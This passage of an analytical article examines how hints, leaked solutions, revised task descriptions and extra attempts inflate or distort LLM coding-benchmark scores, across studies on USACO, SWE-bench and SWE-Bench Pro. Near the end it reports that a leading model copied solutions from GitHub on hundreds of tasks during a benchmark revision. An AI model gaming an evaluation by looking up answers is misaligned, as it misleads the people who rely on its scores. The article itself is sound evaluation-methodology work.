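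GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 problems and GPT-3.5 solved none, so the hints alone weren't enough and GPT-4 clearly contributed something. Some hints only ruled out an approach. For "Hungry Cow", it was enough to tell GPT-4 not to use a heap, a data structure for quickly finding the smallest item. Other hints came closer to the solution. For "Photoshoot", the tutor asked whether the number of steps could be calculated directly from the order of the cows. GPT-4 then replaced its simulation with a count, which was the key idea.

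Another hint seems to do more than clarify the rules. In "The Lost Cow", a farmer starts at position x and walks to x + 1, then x − 2, then x + 4, and so on, until he finds his cow. If he starts at 3 and the cow is at 6, he walks from 3 to 4, back to 1, and then to 6, a total of 9. GPT-4 measured each step from his current position instead of the starting point, so he would walk from 3 to 4, back to 2, and then to 6, a total of 7. It wrote a correct program after the tutor pointed out this mistake. The original description already gave the right positions, so the tutor had found a bug for the model rather than settled an ambiguity.

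A tutor who knows the solution could also help by recognizing a bad program and asking for another before using the single permitted run. If the limit of five programs applied to each attempt, GPT-4 could have written up to 15 programs per problem. Shi and colleagues don't report a comparison in which GPT-4 had the same number of tries and the same person choosing which program to run, but no hints. GPT-4 had failed all 15 problems with several other methods, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the 13 successes, but the hints may not fully explain them either.

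### General instructions chosen for a particular failure

In *Enhancing Computer Programming Education with LLMs*, Wang, Zhou and Chen (2024) tested GPT-4o, a later model, on 20 bronze problems from the same competition. It solved 6 from the problem statement alone and 11 with a seven-step conversation. In the conversation, the model wrote pseudocode, checked its logic, tried it on the sample input, translated it into Python, and checked the result and its format. An instructor or student could comment at each step. The five additional problems included "The Lost Cow".

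The total reached 15 when the researchers added prompts for individual problems, although a footnote leaves it unclear whether all four new programs passed every test. For one problem, they asked GPT-4o to list all possible corner cases (unusual inputs that a program can easily get wrong). For another, they asked it to analyze how its first program's running time would grow and to suggest a faster approach.

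Neither instruction contains any part of a solution, so the only hint is which one the researchers chose. Asking about speed is most useful when the first program was too slow, and someone has to know that before choosing the instruction. If the researchers had used the same two instructions on all 20 problems, the result would be better evidence of what GPT-4o could do without that knowledge.

The three totals also come from increasing amounts of interaction, and the results don't show how many problems GPT-4o would have solved in repeated runs with the plain statement. A longer procedure can also lower a model's score. On 100 easier problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing job-interview questions, the seven-step conversation raised GPT-4o's score from 97% to 100% but lowered that of the small Llama 3 8B from 94% to 74%.

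Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*, include the amount of help in what they measure. Their benchmark, PAIR-Bench, starts with a faulty program. A second model, which can see the correct solution and the failing hidden tests, writes hints at six levels of detail. The first level describes only the symptom, such as an output that is too large. The second identifies the kind of input that causes it. The remaining levels cover what the program fails to keep track of, where the fault is, which idea is missing, and how to implement the correction. A model that remains stuck gets more detailed hints.

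One model may fix its program when given only a description of the symptom, while another needs instructions for the fix. Both would count equally in a final pass rate, but a record of the hint levels shows how much each model still had to work out.

### Whether strong models still benefit

To benefit from a strategy hint, a model needs both room for improvement and the ability to carry out the strategy. Hadhoud and colleagues observed both limits. They divided each contest's problems into three difficulty groups based on human contestants' results. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained from gold editorials, compared with working unaided.

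| Model | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +3.8 | +17.9 | +24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +23.1 | +35.7 | +27.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +38.5 | +39.3 | +17.2 |
| GPT-4o | +19.2 | +3.6 | −3.4 |

GPT-5 solved 24 of the 26 easiest problems unaided, so editorials could add almost nothing on those, but they raised its total on the hardest problems from 11 to 18 of 29. GPT-4o gained on the easiest problems but solved none of the hardest, even with the solution explained. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern. With Gemini's correct comments, Gemma 4 E4B, the strongest of the four small models, gained 2.5 points on easy problems and 20.3 on hard ones. CodeGeeX4-9B, the weakest, gained 27.3 points on easy problems and 6.5 on hard ones.

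GPT-5 is the most capable model that was given expert solutions in these experiments, and stronger models have appeared since. They would presumably gain less on the same 83 problems because they would solve more of them unaided. The pattern in the table suggests that they could still benefit on problems too hard for them to solve unaided, but that is an extrapolation from older models.

In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models, with one model writing a plan and another writing the code. The plans were short numbered lists without code or pseudocode. Unlike the comments in Pan and colleagues' experiment, they went into the prompt alongside the task description. Each planning model wrote three plans per problem, and the researchers used all three without checking which ones worked, so the scores aren't inflated by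 picking the best plans.

GPT-5.6-Sol, the most capable model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, scored 66.86% on 175 recent LiveCodeBench problems when it wrote both the plan and the code. When the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B wrote the code from GPT-5.6-Sol's plans, they scored 68.00% and 71.05%. On these problems, a good plan apparently made up for the difference between a leading model and one with 27 billion parameters.

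All the plans came from language models, so the experiment doesn't show what an expert's plan would add to GPT-5.6-Sol's own. The researchers also turned off thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, wherever they could. With thinking on, GPT-5.6-Sol might have scored higher, and the smaller models might have needed less help.

The effect was also large among smaller models. Qwen3-4B scored 37.71% with plans from Qwen3.5-27B, while Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters, scored 27.43% without a plan. Anyone comparing only those two scores would rank the 4B model higher, even though a different model had planned its solutions.

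## Hints and leaked solutions in repository-level benchmarks

In repository-level benchmarks, an agent has to find and change the right files in a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. As in real software work, the task description is often rougher than a contest problem. It might be a user's complaint that a function ignores one of its options. The person who wrote the description usually didn't write the tests, so it may omit something the tests require, and it may also already contain the fix.

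### From a bug report to a hidden test

SWE-bench, which set the pattern for these benchmarks, takes its 2,294 tasks from GitHub. Each task pairs an issue, which reports a bug or asks for a feature, with a pull request that addresses it, which is a proposed code change with tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the change, but can't see the tests. Its patch, or set of edits, must pass both the tests that the old code failed and others that check whether existing functions still work. The developers' own change is called the gold patch.

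Developers write these tests for their own patch, which can reflect decisions that aren't in the issue. In one issue, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn pointed out that a function ignored its "copy" option. An agent could reasonably make the option work, but the developers had decided to deprecate it. The test requires a deprecation warning in the exact words they had agreed on while discussing the pull request. OpenAI considers the task nearly impossible for an agent that sees only the issue.

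By contrast, an issue in SymPy, the symbolic algebra library, included its author's code for the fix, so an agent only had to copy it.

### How often the issue contains the fix

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) looked for leaked solutions in the results of SWE-agent, a coding agent, running GPT-4. They compared 251 passing patches with the gold patches. In 82 cases (33%), the issue or the comments below it clearly set out the solution. Another 78 patches passed because the tests were weak, although they were wrong, incomplete or made in different places from the developers' changes. Counting only the other 91 patches lowered the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%.

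Leaked solutions account for less than half of that drop. The original results listed 286 tasks (12.47%) as solved, but the logs for only 251 of them show every test passing. Of the 8.5 points lost, about 1.5 come from these unconfirmed passes, 3.4 from weak tests and 3.6 from leaks. The agent might also have solved some of the 82 leaked tasks without the leaked text. Aleithan and colleagues assume that the agent could read the comments as well as the issue, but according to OpenAI's description of the benchmark, agents receive only the issue. If that was the case here, solutions that appeared only in the comments can't have helped.

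The researchers then collected 548 newer issues without solutions in the text, and the share of tasks with a sound patch fell to 0.55%. These issues were posted after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the fixes. The new set also left out Django, a web framework and one of the original 12 projects. Because the researchers made all these changes at once, the second drop doesn't isolate the effect of leaks either.

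*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) classified all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set focused on bug fixes. The descriptions contained the developers' exact fix (the gold patch) in 4.3% of tasks and complete steps to the solution in ordinary language in another 9.7%. In 5.0%, the description proposed a solution that differed from the developers' fix and could mislead an agent. Another 10.0% lacked necessary information, such as the name of a required function or the wording of an error message.

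Aleithan and colleagues found 18 leaks among SWE-agent's 54 passes on SWE-bench Lite, but only about 13 of the benchmark's 300 descriptions contain the exact patch. They must therefore have also counted some solutions that were explained in words or posted in the comments. An agent still has to turn an explanation into code, so these cases are closer to strategy hints than to copied answers.

Xia and colleagues removed tasks whose descriptions contained the exact patch, a misleading solution or too little information, which left 249 tasks. Scores barely changed: their own system went from 32.0% to 33.7%, and SWE-agent with GPT-4 went from 18.0% to 16.9%. One reason is that they removed both tasks that were too easy and tasks that were nearly impossible, which had partly offsetting effects on the scores. They also kept tasks whose descriptions gave the complete solution steps in words. The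 average score can therefore stay stable even when many task descriptions are faulty.

Whether a detail counts as a leak also depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents have to find a bug in interactive software and then fix it. Five agents each passed between 35.0% and 51.5% of the tasks when they had to find the bug themselves, and at least 96% when the prompt described the bug and the expected behavior. SWE-bench agents are supposed to start with a bug report, but giving one to agents in *SWEeper-Bench* removes the harder part of the task, which is finding the bug.

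### The vetting and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first tried to repair SWE-bench by removing bad tasks. It hired 93 Python developers to check 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one. A serious complaint from any reviewer was enough to exclude a task. The reviewers judged 38.3% of the descriptions too vague and found that the tests for 61.1% of the tasks might reject valid solutions. In all, they excluded 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

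GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new benchmark had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. The original benchmark had apparently underestimated GPT-4o's ability because it included unfair tasks.

The review that produced SWE-bench Verified focused on vague descriptions and unfair tests and did not remove the leaks. Aleithan and colleagues classified 37 of SWE-agent's 112 passes on the reviewed set (33%) as leaked solutions, the same share as in the full benchmark.

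In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that models found difficult.

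The most common flaw was a test that required a particular implementation. In one task, users of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, wanted its class diagrams to show type information. The developers' solution added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. An agent could produce correct diagrams using a function with a different name and still fail every test in the file, because the import would crash before any test ran.

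Other tests covered more than the description did. A SymPy pull request fixed three separate problems in one function, but the task description came from the report of only one of them. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI also found that models could recall parts of the benchmark from training, which makes results harder to interpret when a task description omits a required name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A model that recalled this could pass, but an equally skilled programmer who didn't know it would probably choose another name.

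### Adding requirements by hand

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Its makers had tried to prevent missing names by adding text to the prompts. According to Scale Labs, part of the company behind the benchmark, human experts rewrote the original material as a problem statement and a list of requirements. Where necessary, they added an interface, which gives the names and inputs of new functions. They aimed to provide enough information to reproduce the gold patch without prescribing an implementation.

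Later experiments show that agents depend heavily on the added requirements. *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?* (Khatib, Mathews and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on SWE-Bench Pro descriptions with parts removed or altered in 17 ways. Some versions deleted the requirements and interfaces, while others changed only the layout. Daniel Vaughan's blog post *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent? Evidence from 37,671 Outcomes* (2026) reports some of the results in detail. Each model attempted each task three times, and the table shows how much lower the share of tasks solved at least once was than with the full description.

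| Change to the description | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-31B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements removed | −64.6 points | −55.4 points |
| References to files removed | −39.5 | −28.6 |
| Section headers removed | −30.4 | −9.6 |
| Lists turned into running text | −26.6 | −10.8 |

The score with the full description was 100%, which suggests that the comparison included only tasks each model had already solved. If so, part of every drop is due to chance, because a model that succeeds once won't always succeed again. Removing the headers deletes no requirements, so the resulting drop gives a rough idea of how much a score can fall for other reasons. Removing the requirements lowered Qwen's score by 34 points more than removing the headers did, and Gemma's by 46 more, so the content of the requirements clearly mattered.

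The models failed in different ways when information was missing. Qwen searched more of the repository and sometimes ran out of turns, while Gemma chose a plausible interpretation early and wrote a patch for it. Neither model could ask questions, unlike the agents in the earlier clarification experiments.

It is unclear from the drop whether the requirements clarified the task or gave away part of the solution. Khatib and colleagues' other study, of 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 87 agents, suggests that agents benefit from both kinds of information. Issues that suggested a fix had 3.6 times the odds of being solved, other measured features being equal, which would raise a 50% chance to 78%. But the study is observational, and bugs may be easier to fix when the person reporting them can already suggest how. Longer reports had lower odds of success, perhaps because complicated bugs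 take more words to describe.

Bruno, Giagnorio and Bifolco (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, reached a similar result by labeling every sentence in 441 bug reports from the same benchmark. They found that agents benefit most from information that narrows down where to look and what to change. Including this information is useful when the goal is to fix a bug, but in a benchmark it gives the agent part of what it would otherwise have to work out itself.

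The requirements added to SWE-Bench Pro did not solve the problem they were meant to solve. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark, made five months earlier. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. After closer review, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The main faults were tests that demanded unstated implementation details, descriptions that omitted requirements, tests that checked too little, and misleading descriptions. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

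None of OpenAI's four main categories covers descriptions that reveal too much. A benchmark maker who responded to the audit by adding detail to the descriptions could reduce all the unfair failures and still have a worse measure of what agents can do unaided.

### Which names to disclose

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), an IBM study, looks for the smallest addition that would make such tasks fair. It separates two decisions that benchmark makers usually make together: which identifiers to disclose and how much to reveal about each. An identifier is the name of something in a program, such as a function, class, variable or file.

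For the first decision, the study proposes a rule called DefUse. Software compares the old and new versions of the code and tests, and discloses a name if one side defines it and the other uses it:

disclosed names = (defined in new code ∩ used in new tests) ∪ (defined in new tests ∩ used in new code)

The symbol ∩ means that a name must be in both groups, and ∪ combines the two results. In the pylint task, the new code defines get_annotation and the new tests import it, so DefUse would disclose the name. It would not disclose a helper function that appeared in the developers' patch but not in the tests. The second half of the rule covers the reverse case, in which a test creates something that the code must recognize by name.

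The study gives two arguments for the rule. The necessity argument is that every disclosed name could cause an unfair failure if it were withheld, because the original developer chose it freely but the test passes only if the agent uses the same name. The sufficiency argument is that the remaining names can't cause such failures. If a name never passes between the code and the tests, an agent can choose a different one, or do without it, and the test results won't change. Disclosing it would only reveal how the developer organized the solution.

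The first argument shows that a secret name can cause a failure, but not that it usually does. Of 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks where DefUse found at least one name to disclose, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, solved 38 (56%) without hints. Some names may have appeared in the problem statement or followed the project's conventions. The model could also have remembered some fixes from training, as GPT-5.2 did with edit_only.

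The second argument applies only to names, but tests can enforce other arbitrary choices. DefUse would not disclose the exact wording of the scikit-learn warning, for example, because a warning message isn't an identifier. Even if a benchmark followed the rule perfectly, someone would still need to check whether the description covers the tested behavior.

### How much to reveal about each name

For the second decision, the study recommends giving only what a programmer could read from a declaration, the line of code that introduces something. One SWE-Bench Pro task adds a function to Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that detects which locale to use. A locale is a group of settings for language and character encoding. The recommended hint contains this information:

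```text
get_best_parsable_locale (function)
File: lib/ansible/module_utils/common/locale.py (new)
Signature: get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)
```

The tests can now call the function, but the agent still has to work out how to choose a locale. The full hint is 13 times as long and includes the shell command to run, the locales to prefer and the error to raise on failure. Including the command reveals part of the method. The error type is harder to classify, because a test might check for it, and stating it would then be a fair clarification.

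The researchers tested both decisions on five benchmarks. The table shows the results on 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks for four ways of choosing which names to disclose, all of which include the details from the declaration. The three broader methods imitate existing benchmarks. Doc2Feat discloses names that appear in both the new code and the new tests, FEA discloses everything newly defined, and the Pro method discloses the most names.

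| Names disclosed | Mean per task | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.4% | 6.1% | 58.8% |
| DefUse | 1.2 | 13.0% | 15.3% | 69.5% |
| Doc2Feat | 4.8 | 19.8% | 16.0% | 70.2% |
| FEA | 7.7 | 20.6% | 20.6% | 71.8% |
| Pro | 17.2 | 22.1% | 22.1% | 72.5% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, DefUse comes close to the broader methods while disclosing far fewer names. But each model had only one run per task in each setting, and the results vary a good deal by chance. Without hints, Luna solved 77 of the 131 tasks in this experiment and 85 of the same tasks in a separate comparison. That difference of eight tasks is larger than the difference between its results with DefUse (91) and with the broadest method (95). The experiment is therefore too small to rank the four methods for this model, and the gain from DefUse could be 6 tasks or 14, depending on which run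 without hints is the baseline.

The two weaker models gained more from broader disclosure. DeepSeek solved 17 tasks with DefUse and 29 with the Pro method. If the sufficiency argument is right, the tests didn't require the additional names. Those names may have helped by showing DeepSeek which parts the developers' solution had, which would make them a mild strategy hint.

But broader disclosure wasn't always useful. On 40 tasks from another benchmark, FEA-Bench, DeepSeek solved 16 with DefUse and 13 or 14 with the other methods. On 40 Java tasks, it solved 3 without hints, 13 with DefUse and between 12 and 15 with the broader methods.

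In the next table, the DefUse names stay the same and the amount of information about each one varies. The table covers the 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with at least one DefUse name.

| Information about each name | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 10.3% | 2.9% | 55.9% |
| Name only | 22.1% | 10.3% | 54.4% |
| Declaration | 29.4% | 14.7% | 73.5% |
| Declaration and one sentence | 16.2% | 16.2% | 66.2% |
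| Declaration, one sentence and a paragraph on behavior | 27.9% | 23.5% | 57.4% |

All three models did better with declarations than with names alone. This makes sense, because a test that imports a function from a new file will fail if the agent puts the function somewhere else. In the Ansible task, for example, the agent would need to know which file get_best_parsable_locale belongs in, as well as its name.

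The effect of the longer descriptions is much less clear. MiniMax solved more tasks with them, but Luna solved 50 tasks with declarations and 39 with the most detailed hints. There is no obvious reason why more information about the required behavior would make 11 tasks unsolvable, so chance or the layout of the hints may be responsible.

A further test with DeepSeek suggests that the layout of the hints may well affect scores. DeepSeek solved 72.1% of the same 68 tasks with hints containing declarations and both descriptions, compared with 27.9% in the table, where the hints had nominally the same content. The study notes that the two sets of hints were laid out differently and warns against comparing the scores directly. But the 44-point difference between them makes it hard to attribute the rise from 29.4% to 72.1% to the added descriptions alone. Khatib and colleagues had also found that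 removing headers could lower a score.

### Judging whether a hint reveals the solution

Pass rates can't separate a useful clarification from a leaked solution, so the IBM researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna rate each piece of information directly. It used three scales from 0 to 3:

- Necessity (N) is high if an engineer could not find the information without seeing the gold patch.
- Disclosure (D) is high if the information reveals how the solution works.
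- Guidance (G) is high if it tells the agent what to do.

The overall score, N − max(D, G), is necessity minus the larger of disclosure and guidance, so a hint scores well if an agent needs it and it gives little away. Signatures scored best, with 2.45 for necessity and 0 for both disclosure and guidance. Names averaged 1.88 for necessity, between "findable in the repository" and "a free choice", which fits Luna's many successes without hints. The paragraphs on behavior scored 1.82 for necessity but also 1.81 for disclosure, so their overall score was close to zero.

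The zero for disclosure largely reflects the judge's instructions, which define names, locations and signatures as "not leakage". The ratings of the longer descriptions are more informative but less reliable. The judge rated each item three times and gave the same answer every time for only 41–42% of those descriptions. When tested on whether 31 names already existed in the repository, it got 18 right without search results and all 31 with them.

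It's also uncertain whether the result applies to SWE-Bench Pro's own requirements, because the researchers tested imitations that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote after reading the gold patches. They report cosine similarities of 0.84 and 0.90 between the imitations and the human-written texts. But as with the rewritten probability questions, high similarity doesn't show that two texts reveal the same amount of the solution.

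### Repairing the descriptions

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*) later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks after engineers examined the original texts. About half of the 480 had problems with the grading software or environment. Another 141 had tests that required something the description didn't state, and 22 had descriptions that gave away details of the solution or tests. By this count, omissions were over six times as common as leaks. Leaks also caused the most disagreement. Engineers rejected an auditor's complaint on 45 tasks, 26 of which involved an alleged leak.

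The engineers' rule closely matches the distinction between a clarification and a strategy hint. If the gold patch adds a behavior that a hidden test checks, the description must state the behavior, but not how the patch implements it. The engineers removed any task with a test that depended on implementation details, because a fair description would have given away the solution.

One repaired task, from the security scanner vuls, concerns a list of the applications installed on a Mac. If the program can't read an application's name, it should use the folder's name. Agents followed the original description and returned "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No agent solved the task until the engineers added to the description that the program should remove the ".app" ending. All five systems in the comparison then solved it.

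In another task, from the email service Tutanota, the engineers removed information. The original text specified which block of error-handling code to change and which function contained it. The new version specifies only how the application must report a failure in its encryption library, so the agent has to find the relevant code itself.

After each repair, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the gold patch wrote a solution from the new description. The repair stayed only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass is good evidence that the description contains enough information, but it can't show whether the description contains too much, because an engineer would also pass, probably faster, if it gave away the method.

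The clearest results come from 27 tasks with repaired descriptions. Before the repairs, every tested system had failed 18 of these tasks. All the frontier systems now solve 15. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark, but that figure also reflects the removal of 89 tasks and repairs to the grading software, so it doesn't measure the effect of better descriptions alone.

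Even a perfect task description doesn't help if an agent can look up the answer. During the revision, one leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. After the researchers blocked access to GitHub, the model still passed only 237 of them. Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. If the leaks had made no difference, these numbers would have been roughly equal. The revised benchmark cuts agents off from the internet, but it can't remove fixes that a model memorized during training.

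## Separating a better prompt from extra attempts

To measure how much a revised description helped, an evaluator has to know how often the model would have passed with the same number of attempts at the original.

### Five more attempts at the same prompt

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.17 and k = 5, this is 0.61. Someone who reran the original description five times on each unsolved task could therefore expect to solve 61% of them. That is the same share as in the 2022 Copilot study, where Copilot solved 53 of the 87 exercises it had failed after their descriptions were revised.

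The 17% is hypothetical, and the rate needed to match the gain depends on the number of attempts. It would be 37% with two attempts per exercise and 9% with ten. Denny and colleagues recorded only the final description of each exercise and its test results, not the number of attempts. They mention that Copilot suggested different code when they returned to some exercises several weeks later, so reruns could have produced different results.

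The calculation also assumes that all the tasks are equally hard. If half of them had a success rate of 34% and the other half had a success rate of zero, the average would still be 17%, but five attempts per task would solve only 44% of them. Copilot's failures probably included many tasks that more attempts would not have solved, since it failed every exercise that involved certain ideas.

The study lacks a control, but this doesn't show that its gain was luck. In the exercise on moving negative numbers to the front of a list, the added comments named two lists, negative_list and positive_list, and the program that passed used exactly those names, so the comments clearly influenced the code. We don't know how many of the 53 exercises Copilot would have solved without the comments.

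### Repair against independent samples

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, included the missing control in a study of self-repair, where a model gets its own failed program back and tries to correct it. Their models are now of historical interest, but the design is still a good one to copy:

1. The model writes several programs from the original description.
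2. Software runs them on the tests and stops if one passes.
3. For each failed program, the model gets the error message or an input that produced the wrong output. It explains the fault and writes a repaired program.
4. The researchers count every program, original or repaired, and compare the pass rate with that of the same number of independent programs written from the original description.

On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of contest and interview questions, GPT-4's results depended on how it divided its attempts between new programs and repairs. With ten initial programs and one repair of each (20 programs in total), it solved 1.05 times as many problems as with 20 independent samples. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each (22 in total), it solved only 0.97 times as many as with 22 independent samples, probably because ten repairs of a bad program are mostly variations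 on the same bad idea. GPT-3.5 barely gained from repair on these problems, even when it was allowed many attempts.

Counting programs slightly favors repair, because the count leaves out the extra text generated for the explanations in step 3. Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison using total generated text as the budget and found the same overall pattern. There were no hidden tests, so repair also had the advantage of error messages from the same tests that scored the programs. The independent samples were generated without those messages. This advantage makes the cases where repair lost more convincing than those where it won.

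They then tested whether poor explanations were limiting the repairs. Sixteen programmers wrote feedback on 40 failed GPT-4 programs, two pieces per program. GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each piece of human feedback and 25 from each of two explanations of its own. The share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% with GPT-4's explanations to 52.6% with the human feedback. On competition-level problems, it rose from 3.7% to 14.7%.

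The number of repair attempts can't explain this difference, because it was the same for both kinds of feedback. Copied code can't explain much of it either, because only 2 of the 80 human comments contained Python or pseudocode. GPT-4's feedback was obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 for the programmers. But the programmers also suggested large changes of approach somewhat more often, such as treating a problem as a different kind of graph problem. These suggestions are strategy hints, so the better result with human feedback partly measures the programmers' ability.

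### Newer comparisons

Verma's *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested the parts of the feedback separately. Three small models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family attempted 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. In one condition, the model got the original prompt again. In the others, it also saw its failed program, with either only a notice that it was wrong, the test output, or the test output plus an instruction to diagnose the fault in words. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the last retry.

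| Model size | Original prompt only | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The 1.5B model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt. Retries with test output raised this by 12.2 points, which a study without plain retries for comparison would have reported as the benefit of feedback. But the result was 6.1 points lower than with plain retries. When the models were shown their failed programs, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% when they were not.

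That explanation may not apply to revised task descriptions, because Denny and colleagues deleted the failed code before each new attempt, so Copilot couldn't copy it. The choice of comparison group can reverse the conclusion about whether revising a prompt helps, but this doesn't mean that revision itself does harm.

Results for larger models are mixed. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave four models five attempts at each HumanEval task. Repair beat resampling for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% vs. 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% vs. 86.0%), tied for Qwen3 32B, and did worse for Llama 3.1 8B. But repair ran at temperature 0 and resampling at 0.8, so the difference may not come from the error messages alone. The margins are also small, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 81.1%, 82.9% and 84.1% in three runs of the same first prompt at temperature 0.

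*CUDABeaver* (2026) reports that repairing faulty programs for graphics processors beat repeated sampling for four of seven models when each had five calls. The largest gain was 9.9 points, for Qwen3.6-Plus. Sampling did better for two models, including GPT-5.4, by 5.6 points. Stronger models therefore don't always benefit more from repair, and evaluators have to measure repeated sampling as well each time.

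Two prompts given the same number of attempts can still differ in cost. Suppose a plain attempt succeeds 20% of the time and a revised one 30%, but the revised one costs twice as much. For the same money, two independent plain attempts give a 36% chance of at least one success. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compare methods by −ln(1 − p)/c, where p is an attempt's chance of success and c is its cost, and recommend repeating whichever method has the highest value. On 216 contest problems, they found that independent samples solved more than a coding agent did, both at equal cost and at equal numbers of model calls. They counted a problem as solved if the contest's official judge accepted any of the samples. A programmer without such a judge would still have to identify the correct program among the samples.

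### Specine: a model that revises its own task descriptions

Software can also do the rewriting. Tian and Chen (2026), in *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, built a system called Specine, which assumes that a program often fails because the model has misread the task. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a program from the original description. Separately, and without using that program, it writes some tests.
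2. Software runs the program on these tests and on the public tests that came with the task. If it passes them all, Specine returns it.
3. Otherwise, the model reads only the failed program and writes the description that the program appears to implement.
4. The model compares this reconstruction with the original and adds whatever seems to be missing. It chooses from ten categories, including the purpose of the task, key concepts, output requirements, explained examples and edge cases.
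5. It writes a new program from the expanded description. Specine keeps the addition if the program passes more public tests, using the model's own tests to break ties.
6. After at most ten rounds, Specine returns the best program by the same criterion.

Most of the ten categories are clarifications, but "Hints or Tips" lets the model recommend an algorithm or data structure. The model writes these hints itself, so they don't supply anyone else's solution.

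Public tests and the model's own tests guide the revision, and separate private tests determine the score, so a program can't score well just by fitting the tests used to revise it. Because the public examples in APPS weren't executable, Tian and Chen moved three private tests per problem into the public set and excluded them from the scoring.

In tests of four models on five sets of contest-style problems, Specine had the highest pass rate in all 20 combinations. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on 300 APPS problems, including those for versions of Specine with one part removed or replaced.

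| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt from the original description | 33.7% |
| Specine without the ten categories | 42.7% |
| Specine with categories chosen at random | 50.3% |
| Specine with test results instead of the reconstructed description | 52.0% |
| Full Specine | 56.3% |

The 22.7-point gain over a single attempt combines the effects of better descriptions, up to ten further programs, and a way of choosing among them. The reduced versions give a rough idea of the proportions. Without the ten categories, the model could still rewrite the description freely and try again, and it gained 9 points. The categories added almost 14 more, which extra attempts alone probably don't explain.

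Tian and Chen compared Specine with ten other methods, but none of them just generates several programs from the original description and picks one using the same tests. Several of the methods also had up to ten rounds, so Specine's advantage over those is more informative than its advantage over a single attempt. Specine also used far more tokens than single attempts did, 14.41 million compared with 0.61 million over all five benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini. With that many tokens, the model could have attempted every task more than 20 times.

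Specine also treats every detected failure as a misreading, although the cause could be a bug or an unlucky sample. In one example with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the first program passed none of the private tests. After Specine added the purpose of the task, the next program passed 77.56% of them. The pass rate rose to 80% after a note on input requirements and to 100% after a hint in the sixth round. Each round also drew a new program at temperature 0.8, so some of the improvement could have come from resampling rather than better understanding.

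### HERO: a prompt learned from other tasks

Another kind of system writes one set of general instructions for a whole benchmark. A reflective prompt optimizer is a program that has a language model read examples of successes and failures and propose better instructions. Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, tested one on Python programming with GPT-5. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks require many different software libraries, it used four separate groups of tasks:

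1. The optimizer reads programs and run results from 250 diagnostic tasks and proposes several revised prompts.
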